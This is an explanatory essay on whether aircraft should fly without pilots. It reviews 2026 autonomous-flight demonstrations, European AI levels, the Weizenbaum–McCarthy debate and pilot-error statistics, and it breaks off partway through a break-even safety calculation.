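# Should aircraft fly without pilots? The case for and against building and deploying autonomous aircraft control

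## What autonomous aircraft control is, and what it can do in 2026

Autonomous aircraft control is software that chooses and carries out an aircraft's actions in flight without needing a human to command or approve each one. With the automation already used on airliners, by contrast, the crew sets a target, such as an altitude, heading or runway, and the machine moves the controls to reach it. The debate about autonomous control is about two questions: whether a machine can perform the task of flying an aircraft (feasibility), and whether anyone should build such a machine or put it into service, given everyone it affects (desirability). Two events in 2026 were relevant to feasibility. A converted Cessna crossed the United States without its onboard pilot touching the controls, and Brazil's aviation regulator certified software that raises an airliner's nose off the runway at take-off.

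### The ladder of automation

The autopilot is the most basic form of autonomous control. The crew enters a route, a height and a speed, and the autopilot works the control surfaces to hold them. On an airliner it does this for most of the flight, but it does not choose the route and cannot judge whether the route is still a good one. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems and aviation safety at Stanford University, says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that modern cockpits have a lot of automation, but all of it is narrow in scope.

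An automatic landing system flies the aircraft onto the runway. It typically follows radio beams from the ground, lifts the nose just before touchdown and keeps the aircraft on the centreline as it slows. Commercial aircraft began using automatic landing about 50 years ago, according to FlightGlobal, and Aviation Week's *Embraer Introduces Automatic Takeoffs For E2 Family* describes it as standard for decades. The crew still chooses the runway, lowers the wheels and flaps, and breaks off the landing if something looks wrong.

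Flight-envelope protection limits what the pilot can make the aircraft do. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so engineers can program limits into those computers. One common limit applies to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a certain angle, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. *Special Conditions* (2017), issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the Embraer ERJ 190-300 regional jet, describes a function that caps the angle of attack in normal low-speed flight. The crew cannot override this function, but it applies only within that small region of flight.

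At higher levels of autonomy, there are fewer people in the cockpit. Many light aircraft and some business jets already fly with one pilot, and manufacturers and regulators have discussed two ways of bringing airliners closer to that. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there is only one pilot for the whole flight. At the next level, a remote supervisor on the ground oversees one or more aircraft and can change their instructions. At the highest level, no human follows the flight as it happens. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, comes close to this level for the last minutes of a flight.

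The picture of a ladder is misleading in one respect, because removing the pilot from the aircraft does not necessarily remove human control. A pilot at a ground station can fly a military drone with a joystick. The Cessna that crossed the United States had someone in the cockpit, but nobody flew it by hand.

### Europe's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for artificial intelligence, which it sorts by the relation between the system and its human user. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) gives four levels:

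- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information automatically, without direct interaction with a user and without any link to a decision.
- Level 1: AI helps a human to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- Level 2: humans and AI cooperate or collaborate, and the system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3: the system operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

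Some of these levels have sublevels. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* divides Level 1 into Level 1A, general assistance to humans, and Level 1B, assistance with the thinking behind a decision.

European rulemaking has so far concentrated on the lower levels. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, from November 2025, prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that a second, due in 2026, is meant to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance exploring Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. The draft is still some distance from a rule under which an airline could apply to fly at that level.

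The scale covers AI, but much cockpit automation is not AI in the usual sense. An autopilot runs on control rules that engineers wrote and can check line by line. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, and EASA notes that this behaviour may be hard to describe fully through the requirements that govern conventional development. Two systems that look the same to a passenger can therefore pose very different problems for the regulator.

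### The pilot in command, and the second pilot

Every flight has a pilot in command. United States regulations give this person final authority over the flight and legal responsibility for it, and allow them to depart from other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. A captain remains pilot in command even while the first officer or the autopilot flies the landing, so software could in principle do all of the flying while a person remained pilot in command.

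Large airliners also carry a second pilot, and United States airline rules require at least two. One pilot flies while the other monitors, works the radio and reads the checklists, and they swap these jobs from flight to flight. Each can catch the other's mistakes, share the work when several things go wrong together, and take over if the other falls ill. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told CNN that two well-trained, rested pilots will always be the most important safety feature of an airline flight. His union represents more than 79,000 pilots and has an obvious stake in keeping two pilots on board, though the reasons for doing so do not depend on that interest.

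Those reasons have little to do with skill at the controls. "Flying" in the everyday sense means hand-eye control, such as keeping the wings level, tracking the centreline and judging when to raise the nose. A large part of a pilot's work, though, is planning, diagnosing problems, talking to people and making decisions. Suppose a passenger has chest pains three hours into an ocean crossing. The autopilot keeps holding height and course while the crew finds out from the cabin how serious the case is, compares the airports within reach, checks their weather and runway lengths against the aircraft's fuel and weight, agrees a new route with air traffic control, and decides whether to divert. If a warning light comes on in the meantime, someone must also work out whether the fault is in the engine or the sensor. These tasks make up most of the job on such a day, and a conventional autopilot does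 none of them.

Merlin Labs, an American start-up, took a CNN reporter up in a Cessna Caravan whose software listened to radio instructions, answered in a synthetic voice and prepared the turn. The aircraft turned only after test pilot Matt Diamond said "Authorize". The controller was a mock one and the aircraft was labelled "experimental", so the flight showed that software can handle radio exchanges in a trial, with a pilot approving what follows. In the same report, Kochenderfer called the newer AI systems promising because they are designed to handle a wider range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation can, but he thinks the industry has a long way to go in making them robust.

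### Joby's crossing of the United States

Joby Aviation, a Californian company better known for its electric air taxi, crossed the United States with a converted Cessna Caravan, a turboprop that usually carries freight or a few passengers. The autonomy system came from Xwing, whose autonomy division Joby bought in 2024. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), the aircraft covered 3,199 miles from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina. It taxied, took off, navigated and landed without any control input from the safety pilot, who was aboard to take over if needed.

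New Atlas' *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (2026) reports that the Caravan departed on 7 September and arrived on 14 September, with stops at Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The system sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar (laser ranging). The Caravan flew under an FAA experimental certificate for research and development, and the FAA required a qualified safety pilot aboard.

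The other human role was on the ground. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) calls the method supervised autonomy, in which a remote pilot serves as pilot in command, supervises the flight, updates the flight plan and speaks to air traffic control through the aircraft's ordinary radios. During the crossing, the supervisors sat in California and at Shaw, at times 2,323 miles from the aircraft, and the remote pilot held legal responsibility for the flight.

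Joby says the Caravan rerouted around thunderstorms in real time and coped with Phoenix Deer Valley, one of the country's busiest airports for small aircraft. Both are harder tests than flying in an empty sky over a home airfield. But the remote pilot's duties included changing the flight plan, so the detours don't show that software alone assessed the weather and chose how to respond. The evidence that software can physically control the aircraft is much stronger, because nobody in the cockpit helped with that.

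By its own count, Joby has logged more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours with the system, including an exercise in August 2025 in which ground stations on Guam operated the aircraft from nearly 4,000 miles away. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* lists autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing, new flight plans during a mission, and landings at unfamiliar airfields using onboard sensors and external imagery, which lends some support to the account of what the aircraft can do. The Air Force is not a fully independent source, because it is a customer whose contracts support the flight trials.

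The safety pilot was aboard in case something failed, but the crossing was uneventful and the pilot did nothing, so the flight also left that role untested. Case, in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*, points out that to operate routine cargo flights with an empty cockpit, Joby would have to show that remote oversight can cover the safety pilot's role, and get approval for it. If the data link is lost, the remote pilot cannot take over, so this is the case where adequate oversight matters most and is hardest to show.

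### Embraer's automatic take-off

The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer announced on 30 November 2026 that Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC) had certified its Auto Takeoff System for the E195-E2, a regional passenger jet. The system automates rotation, which is raising the nose to leave the ground, and the first part of the climb. Pilots had always done this by hand. Raising the nose too slowly uses up runway, and raising it too far makes the tail strike the ground. Embraer's software pitches the aircraft up to a safe angle, then pitches it up further to gain height as soon as the wheels are off the ground. The aircraft can therefore use less runway, or carry more weight from the same runway. This is a large part of the system's commercial appeal, and *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (The Rio Times, 2026) lists London City, Key West and Santos Dumont in Rio de Janeiro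 among the airports Embraer has in mind.

Pilots still do most of the take-off with Embraer's automatic system. Before certification, Embraer's engineers told FlightGlobal that the crew lines the aircraft up, arms the system, engages the autopilot and autothrottle, and makes the standard call-outs as the speed builds. At the call of "rotate" the pilot does nothing, and a pilot who pulls back out of habit disconnects the system. Charpentreau (2026), in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, cites the FAA's description that the system activates when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position, and that they remain responsible for staying on the centreline, with some automatic help from the rudder. Luis Carlos Affonso, then Embraer's head of engineering, called the system automatic and not autonomous. That seems right, since it carries out one manoeuvre after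 people have made every decision leading up to it.

The design also relies on the pilots when it fails. Engineers call it "fail passive" because, after a single failure, it disconnects without disturbing the flight path and returns control to the crew. This is sensible with two pilots at the controls, but an aircraft without pilots would need a system that keeps working after the failure. The certification of a fail-passive system is therefore little evidence that a system able to do this could be certified.

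ANAC had to amend its requirements before certifying the software. Charpentreau explains that the existing performance standards were written for a pilot who raises the nose at a predetermined speed, so in September 2026 the agency issued a special condition to account for variations in that speed under automatic control. So far, only Brazil has approved the software. Embraer had first offered the function for late 2025, and its announcement did not include a date for entry into service.

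### How far feasibility is settled

Computers can hold an aircraft steady in a crosswind, and it is close to settled that they can do the rest of the hand-eye work of flying in normal operations. Automatic systems have landed airliners for decades, and Joby's Caravan has combined taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing at several airports. Software has flown a fighter in practice dogfights against a human pilot, and China has certified a small passenger drone that flies with no pilot aboard.

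Whether software can do the rest of the pilot's work is still an open question. Neither the crossing nor the Embraer certificate shows that software can, without human help, diagnose a fault its designers did not foresee or weigh a passenger's illness against the risk of landing on a short runway. Neither demonstrates a whole flight of a large airliner without a crew. Regulators have only begun to certify learned components. ANAC (2025) announced a special condition for neural networks and machine learning in aircraft in December 2025, when it approved an onboard system for an Embraer aircraft. And 800 hours of flying with a safety pilot in reserve is far too little to measure how often rare, serious failures occur.

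## The argument that "should we?" outranks "can we?"

Even if engineers closed these gaps, and software could diagnose unforeseen faults, judge a diversion and fly an airliner from gate to gate, it would still be an open question whether airlines should use it. *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?*, a short, informal column in the aviation magazine AVweb, made this point in autumn 2020, soon after software had beaten an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. It called the technical question trivial by comparison. The writer, whom readers addressed as Paul, was almost certainly Paul Bertorelli, the magazine's regular columnist at the time. The column's argument needs some repair before it applies to aircraft.

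### The column and the claim it answers

The columnist was replying to Jerry Gregoire, founder of the flight-simulator company Redbird. Gregoire had made a video arguing that automation will not replace pilots, which Plane & Pilot's *Will Automation Replace Pilots?* recommended to its readers. *Never obsolete* (Gregoire, 2020) makes the same argument in print. His main example is a self-driving car on a Texas highway at night. Robbers have set a line of traffic cones across its lanes. The car is programmed not to use the oncoming lanes, so it stops, and men with clubs approach from behind. A human driver would guess what the cones are for and drive over them. Gregoire calls this ad-libbing. He thinks pilots do it on every flight, and he ties it to consciousness, which nobody knows how to turn into rules. He doesn't think neural networks solve the problem, because they classify patterns, can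 fail when a pattern changes slightly, and carry little over from one situation to the next.

This is a good argument against trusting a fixed list of rules, but it does not justify "never". Gregoire describes a weakness of the neural networks of 2020, and he gives no reason why a machine would have to be conscious to cope with the cones.

Gregoire also relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The proof rules out a checker that works in every case, but flying an aircraft does not require one, and nobody has shown that human pilots can solve the general problem either.

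The columnist predicted that automated systems would eventually replace pilots, but he called the matter trivial because the higher-order question is "would you want them to?" He thought flying takes no exceptional intelligence. Machines handle the hand-eye part easily and can do some of the analysis, he wrote, and airline flying is more regimented than a dogfight. He did not care whether a computer thinks as a human does, so long as it does intelligent things, and he pointed out that human pilots think themselves into disasters, for example by wrongly believing they have enough fuel.

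He explained that he was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and of the guardrails on how people develop and use it, rather than of passengers who fear an empty cockpit. He wrote that AGI could be a horror in malign hands, and that clearing a robot for take-off is child's play by comparison. So the column treats pilotless aircraft as the easy case and doesn't argue against them.

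### From general AI to the cockpit

As written, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Computers will eventually be able to do what pilots do.
2. Whether a machine can do something does not settle whether people should want it to.
3. General AI could do enormous harm, depending on how people develop it and who controls it.
4. So the question of whether people should want such machines matters more than the question of whether a machine can fly.

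The third step is about general AI, but the column's evidence from civil aviation is about narrow systems. The columnist noted that Garmin's Autoland needs very little processing power, and that a Diamond DA42 had flown autonomously five years earlier using careful programming and no serious AI. If narrow software is enough to fly an aircraft, the dangers of general AI are no reason to keep that software out of the cockpit.

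In a reply that AVweb printed, a reader signing as YARS drew much the same line. He wanted expert systems, which apply rules that people have written, and no machine learning in civil aircraft, because pilots must be able to anticipate what other aircraft will do. (He assumed that a learned component goes on changing in service. Engineers can freeze it after training.)

A version of the argument that reaches the cockpit needs premises of its own:

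1. Software can do a pilot's work, or will be able to.
2. This ability is not in itself a reason to let software do the work.
3. Replacing pilots changes more than the quality of the flying. It changes who has authority over the flight, who answers for deaths, and who bears the risk and who gains.
4. Somebody still has the power to refuse, or to set conditions.
5. So the decision to replace pilots depends on the desirability question, and no demonstration flight can settle it.

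Another reader, Gary B., came close to stating the third premise. He expected autonomous airliners to become technically possible, but asked whether they would be ethically and legally possible. He also asked whether the airline, the manufacturer or the programmer would be responsible if passengers died.

The meaning of "outranks" is less obvious. The two questions are equal in that a "no" to either keeps pilotless aircraft on the ground. But if pilotless flight is desirable, engineers have a reason to find out whether it is feasible, while feasibility alone gives nobody a reason to go ahead. A "no" on feasibility also often holds only until the technology improves. In this sense desirability comes first, though that doesn't make feasibility trivial.

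### Ozbekhan, Weizenbaum and McCarthy

The argument is much older than the column. In *The Triumph of Technology*, the planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan (1967) attacked the move from ability to obligation. The subtitle, "'can' implies 'ought'", reverses an old principle of ethics. He meant it as a criticism of a civilisation that regards its technology as triumphant and comes to treat whatever it can do as something it must do. Ozbekhan discussed the problem in terms of normative planning, which means deciding what ends are worth having before considering what means are available. In aviation, the move from "can" to "ought" would be to conclude that airlines should prepare for empty cockpits solely because a Cessna crossed the country with nobody touching the controls.

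Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known statement of this view in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation, and he was disturbed by how much people read into it. He wrote that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans," a passage quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025).

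In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach. He based his argument instead on the claim that a computer learns from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence stays alien to ours in some human affairs. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) reduced the book's argument to three steps: it is wrong to cause anyone to treat people as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture all of human experience; and it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that need understanding and empathy.

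Psychotherapy was Weizenbaum's main example. He feared that a patient whose therapist was a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. He answered the objection that the patient might get better by noting that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders but harms the patient in other ways.

Much of this may not apply to pilots. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* sets out Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding, a calculation that people can ultimately program, and choosing, which takes judgement. Most flying is deciding in this sense, and software that holds a glide path doesn't treat anyone as an object. The passenger with chest pains is a harder case, because someone has to weigh one person's life against added risk to everyone else aboard, which Weizenbaum would presumably call a choice. His argument therefore supports leaving some choices to a person but gives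 hardly any reason to have that person fly the aircraft.

Buchanan preferred the rule of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wanted to give people the tasks that belong to people and computers the tasks that belong to computers. This rule suits a cockpit well, but it doesn't define which tasks belong to each.

Two other parts of Weizenbaum's case fit aviation better than the point about empathy. One is that large AI programs are incomprehensible. University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. A person may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move. The other, which Buchanan takes from the book, is that managers and doctors stop feeling responsible for decisions a program has made.

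John McCarthy, who headed artificial intelligence research at Stanford and had coined the field's name, circulated a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book in the spring of 1976. In the version printed in Physics Today (1977), he complained that Weizenbaum argued by moral invective and condemned certain experiments as "obscene" without claiming that they were dangerous or would not work. A reader's letter, *Book-review complaint* (1977), objected that the magazine had given the book to a man whose work it criticised. That objection to the choice of reviewer is fair, but it does not answer McCarthy's arguments.

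McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) was more careful than the review. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist premature, but asked what would be immoral about trying to write one if it underwent medicine's customary tests for efficacy and side effects. He argued that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of the personality, it does not cure people, so there is no need to call it a cure with a hidden moral drawback. He disputed the claim that computers cannot understand humans because their experience differs, citing people who are deaf, mute and blind yet develop a view of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. He also feared that critics of technology were seeking power of approval over scientific work.

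McCarthy's method is close to what aviation regulators already do when they certify equipment. But someone has to decide what counts as a side-effect. A trial of a pilotless airliner would record hard landings and missed instructions, but it would record that nobody aboard had authority over the flight only if someone had put that on the list beforehand. Weizenbaum helps lengthen the list, and McCarthy is right that each item must be stated clearly and checked. Buchanan similarly objected to Weizenbaum's suggestion that some refusals need no explanation, arguing that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists give no reasons. A regulator who refused to allow pilotless airliners would also need to give reasons.

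### "Ought" implies "can"

There is a logical case for putting feasibility first. According to a principle usually credited to Kant, nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If O(p) means that people ought to bring about p, and ◇p means that they can, the principle is:

O(p) → ◇p

On this view, people must find out what they can do before they can know what they ought to do. The principle does not support Ozbekhan's slide, which runs the arrow the other way, from ◇p to O(p). Nor does it stop anyone from ruling something out early. Putting "not p" in place of p gives:

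O(¬p) → ◇¬p

A duty to refrain therefore requires only that people can refrain. Airlines can already refrain from flying passengers without pilots, so a regulator could justify a ban before anyone knew whether the software could do the job.

The principle does restrict people who say that airlines have a duty to replace pilots to save lives. They first have to show that a machine can do the work. If Gregoire were right about "never", debating deployment would be pointless, but people would still have to ask whether to spend money on trying. Companies and governments make that decision before they know what is feasible.

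### Safety as a technical finding

The two questions also overlap. In the loosest sense, a machine "can" land an aircraft if it has done so once, but a passenger needs to know how often it fails. Let p now be the probability of a fatal accident on one flight, and t the highest probability people will accept. The system is safe enough if p ≤ t. Engineers estimate p, and a moral argument about airliners that ignored it would be very weak.

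Flight tests cannot determine t, however. Regulators can base it on the safety of aircraft already flying, as the test of an equivalent level of safety does, but that is also a choice. They could instead require software to be ten times safer than a crew, or accept slightly less safety for freight flights over empty ocean. Someone must also decide whether p should include people on the ground, and how certain the estimate must be before the aircraft carry paying passengers.

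The overlap shows that "trivial" was the wrong word. The columnist's own case depends on technical claims, such as that machines are more consistent than people. He asked whether an AI pilot could have handled the failures behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes better than the crews did, and left the question open. Only engineers can answer it, and a yes would be a strong reason to want an AI pilot.

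### If it is coming anyway

If machines are certain to replace pilots, as the columnist predicted, his question of whether anyone wants them to seems pointless. He quoted the historian George Dyson's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines. He also compared airliners with sushi. He reported that robots make 80 percent of the sushi sold in Japan, and that the Japanese embraced them because they made an expensive food affordable.

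In *Will computers ever fly alone?*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, a NASA expert does not share the prediction and expects the pilot's role to change rather than disappear. But the argument would fail even if the prediction were right. The sushi robots show that customers will buy a cheaper product, not that it was impossible to keep that product off the market. And "eventually" leaves open most of what a regulator decides: whether replacement comes in 2035 or 2095, for parcels or for people, and with or without a remote supervisor.

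The French social theorist Jacques Ellul would have found this reply too easy. In *The Technological System*, he mocked the idea that people need only become aware of technology and take hold of controls that no one is holding. He was right that awareness alone stops nothing, but in aviation, regulators have the power to restrict new technology. The FAA required Joby to carry a safety pilot across the United States, and Embraer could not certify its automatic take-off in Brazil until the country's regulator, ANAC, had amended its requirements.

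It is harder to say whether such agencies would hold out against an industry that badly wanted empty cockpits. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) sees a significant risk that AI regulation will stay toothless in the face of economic and political power. Timing is also a problem, because a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on and hard to undo later. So the fourth premise of the cockpit argument, that somebody can still refuse, holds for airliners in 2026 but could stop being true.

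### The cost of refusing

Refusing to allow autonomous control can also lead to deaths. In an invented example, airlines make 40 million flights a year. Human crews have one fatal accident in every 10 million flights, or four a year, while software would have one in every 20 million, or two a year. A regulator who refused to allow the software would accept two more fatal accidents every year. Buchanan saw this problem in Weizenbaum's position, which at its extreme would mean choosing the worst human decision-maker over the best program.

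No reply fully answers this objection. It shows that refusing is not automatically the cautious option, but it is still an argument about what people should do, so it does not put "can we?" ahead of "should we?". Its strength depends on whether the saving is real, and no such system has flown enough to show that.

The answer also depends on what pilotless aircraft are compared with. Gregoire welcomes Autoland, emergency descent systems and displays that show the runway before the pilot can see it, but he would still keep the pilot. He accepts that people may hand over responsibility to AI if the advantages justify the risks. If crews with this help had one fatal accident in 30 million flights, the same arithmetic would favour keeping them.

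Weizenbaum would answer that deaths are not the only harm that matters. That objection is serious in psychotherapy, where he feared harm to the patient's idea of himself, but it is weak for airliners, since few passengers would think less of themselves because software had flown their plane. If software alone proved clearly safer than a crew assisted by software, anyone who still objected would need a stronger reason, such as the lack of anyone to hold responsible for a crash.

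### Building and deploying

Most of these reasons count against deploying the software. A company can build and test a pilotless freighter for years with a safety pilot aboard and never carry a customer. According to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of Weizenbaum's book, the book claims both that computers ought not to engage in some activities and that people ought not to do some research.

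The claim about research needs more support, because research also produces the knowledge needed to decide about deployment. Nobody could estimate a system's accident rate if building it were forbidden. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side-effects, but Buchanan objected that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport has unforeseeable side-effects.

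Some reasons against building remain. People can copy a finished system, sell it or turn it to another purpose, and those who paid for it will press to use it. Müller points out that a technology makes some uses easier and therefore more frequent, so its designers share responsibility for them. Weizenbaum objected to military funding of speech recognition on these grounds. He wrote that the chief sponsor saw it as a big step towards a fully automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping. Joby's Caravan shows how close civil and military uses can be, since its autonomy system has also flown in an Air Force exercise.

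Weizenbaum also told a story, summarised in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, about offering a technical alternative in place of a moral objection. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

### What a perfect machine would leave unsolved

Better engineering could remove many of the objections to pilotless aircraft. We can identify these by imagining software that never fails and that nobody can hack. Such software would eliminate the three risks that worry Gregoire, which are hacking, bias, and instructions that fail to capture what the pilot meant, as when an order to reach Amarillo as quickly as possible leads to airspace violations and a broken engine. He thinks bias is the hardest to fix, but all three concern how well the machine works.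 Better engineering could also make programs easier to understand. Buchanan wanted programs that could show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that a manager could accept responsibility for the output.

Other objections would remain even if the software were perfect. Pilots would still lose their jobs, nobody aboard would have authority over the flight, and air forces would still want the technology. Better engineering makes some of these problems worse, because cheaper and more capable software strengthens the case for dismissing crews and is more attractive for use in weapons. The columnist's fear of AGI in malign hands is a similar objection, since the danger grows with the machine's abilities.

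If autonomous control software never crashed an aircraft, nobody would need to ask who was to blame for the deaths. Real software will eventually crash one. Engineers can make crashes rarer, but they cannot settle who must answer for them, which takes a law or a contract.

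## Whether a machine would be safer than pilots, and how anyone could know

Much of the case for replacing pilots rests on the belief that software would crash aircraft less often than people do. Matthew George, the chief executive of Merlin Labs, gave the usual reason when he told CNN that human error still causes 80 percent of aviation accidents. That figure alone doesn't show how many accidents a machine would prevent, because accident records leave out the flights on which something went wrong and the crew dealt with it, as a machine would also have to do.

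### Where the 80 percent comes from

The figure of 70 to 80 percent goes back at least to 2001. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, cites the researchers Wiegmann and Shappell, who linked human error to that share of civil and military accidents. A 2013 FAA slide says pilot error was a primary factor in 66 to 75 percent of accidents. These are different claims, because human error includes the mistakes of mechanics, controllers and designers, which removing pilots would not eliminate, and an error that contributed to an accident need not be its main cause. The 70 to 80 percent figure also combines civil and military flying, so it may not hold for airlines.

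Pilots are often the last people who could have prevented an accident. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj argue in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023) that investigators who work backwards through the chain of events therefore tend to blame something the crew did or failed to do.

Some of these errors also begin with the automation. PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, found a manual-handling error in over 60 percent of the accident reports it reviewed. These errors tended to occur when crews had difficulty taking over from the automation and when its behaviour was not apparent to them. Such an accident can be recorded as human error even though the cockpit's design contributed to it. A fully autonomous aircraft might still avoid this kind of accident, since it would have no pilot to hand control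 back to.

In 2016 Uber, which was planning a network of air taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, replied that this assumes pilots make flying less safe. They added that neither Uber's vision nor NASA's own research plans considered what pilots do every day to keep flights safe.

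They compared the mistake to one in a story about Abraham Wald, who advised the Allied military in the Second World War. A team had plotted the bullet holes on returning aircraft and assumed that the places with the most holes needed more armour. Wald told them to armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. In aviation safety, the missing cases are the flights that a crew kept out of trouble. Hardly anyone studies them, although investigators study nearly every serious accident.

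### The present accident rate

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The most common were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Eight accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights (about 0.18 per million), compared with one for every 3.5 million (about 0.29 per million) a decade earlier.

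Fatal accidents are now so rare that one or two can account for most of a year's deaths. In 2025, two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for over 77 percent of the deaths on board. Accident rates also vary widely by region and aircraft type. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86 accidents of all kinds per million flights that year and those in North Asia had 0.16, while turboprops had 4.08 and jets 1.03. IATA counts only commercial flights by aircraft of at least 5,700 kg, so these figures don't cover small aircraft such as the Cessna Caravans that Joby and Merlin have flown.

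### Counting what pilots prevent

PARC/CAST combined accident and incident reports, interviews, and data from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights and record threats and errors. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20 percent of these flights and in over half of the major incidents the group reviewed, where the crews dealt with them successfully. Investigators named malfunctions as a factor in 15 percent of the accidents. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60 percent of normal flights, and only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned.

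Holbrook used the 20 percent figure in a thought experiment. Jets worldwide made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 percent of the accidents, it played a part in about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20 percent of the other flights, they did so about 48.8 million times, or more than 157,000 times for each accident involving human error. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by a NASA team in the pilots' union magazine, presents this ratio as the number of times pilots intervened to keep flights safe for each such accident.

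But pilots did not avert a crash every time they managed one of the 157,000 malfunctions. If they had, one flight in five would have crashed without them. PARC/CAST noted that most malfunctions do not lead to accidents or incidents, and it defined a threat broadly, as something that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margins. Aircraft carry backup systems, and many malfunctions require only a checklist, which software could run.

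Sarter and colleagues analysed 14 accidents in which the crew much more clearly prevented a worse outcome, such as United Airlines flight 232, on which 185 people survived the loss of all three hydraulic systems. The crews adapted checklists that did not quite fit, or worked out a solution by trial and error. This is good evidence that people can cope with failures nobody planned for, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they succeed, because the researchers chose the cases for their outcomes. The researchers also compared five accidents in which both engines had stopped, and found that the outcomes differed greatly, partly because of what the crews did. A machine therefore has to match typical crews, who do less well than the best.

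Smaller corrections are harder to find, because nothing goes wrong afterwards. Holbrook and colleagues ran an algorithm on recordings of 1,000 flights, half of which had been too fast at 1,000 feet, to identify earlier conditions that predicted the excess speed. They then looked for flights that had those conditions but did not end up too fast. On one, the pilot had reset the selected speed in time, and on another, the pilot had slowed the descent.

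Researchers and airlines are trying to collect more of this evidence. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes using language models to search the reports pilots file after an event, and Aviation Week reports that American Airlines and Southwest have programmes to collect data on what crews do well. But none of the studies described here estimates how many flights per million would have ended in a fatal crash if the pilots had not acted, and that number is needed to compare pilots with software.

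### The break-even calculation

The comparison can be written as a formula:

Δ = N + M − P

Replacing pilots with software makes flying safer only if it reduces the number of fatal accidents per million flights. Software would avoid some accidents that pilots cause, but it would also cause new ones and fail to save some flights that pilots would have saved. The 80 percent claim is about the accidents avoided and leaves out the other two groups.

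N is unlikely to be zero. Lutat's *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work* cites the roboticist Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot. One lesson she drew for AI from self-driving cars was that human errors in coding replace human errors in operation. A coding error can also affect many aircraft at once, because every aircraft running the software has the same fault, whereas a tired pilot endangers one flight.

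M depends on how many flights pilots save and how many of those the software could save as well. If S is the number of saves per million flights and h is the share that the software handles, then:

M = S(1 − h)

Setting Δ to zero gives the share at which software and pilots are equally safe:

h = 1 − (P − N)/S

As an illustration, suppose that pilots cause 0.12 fatal accidents per million flights, roughly two-thirds of the present total, and that they save 100 flights per million. Suppose also that the software would avoid every pilot-caused accident and has no faults of its own, so N is zero. It must then handle more than 99.88 percent of the saves to be safer than the pilots. If its own faults cause 0.06 fatal accidents per million flights, it must handle more than 99.94 percent. The result depends heavily on the number of saves:

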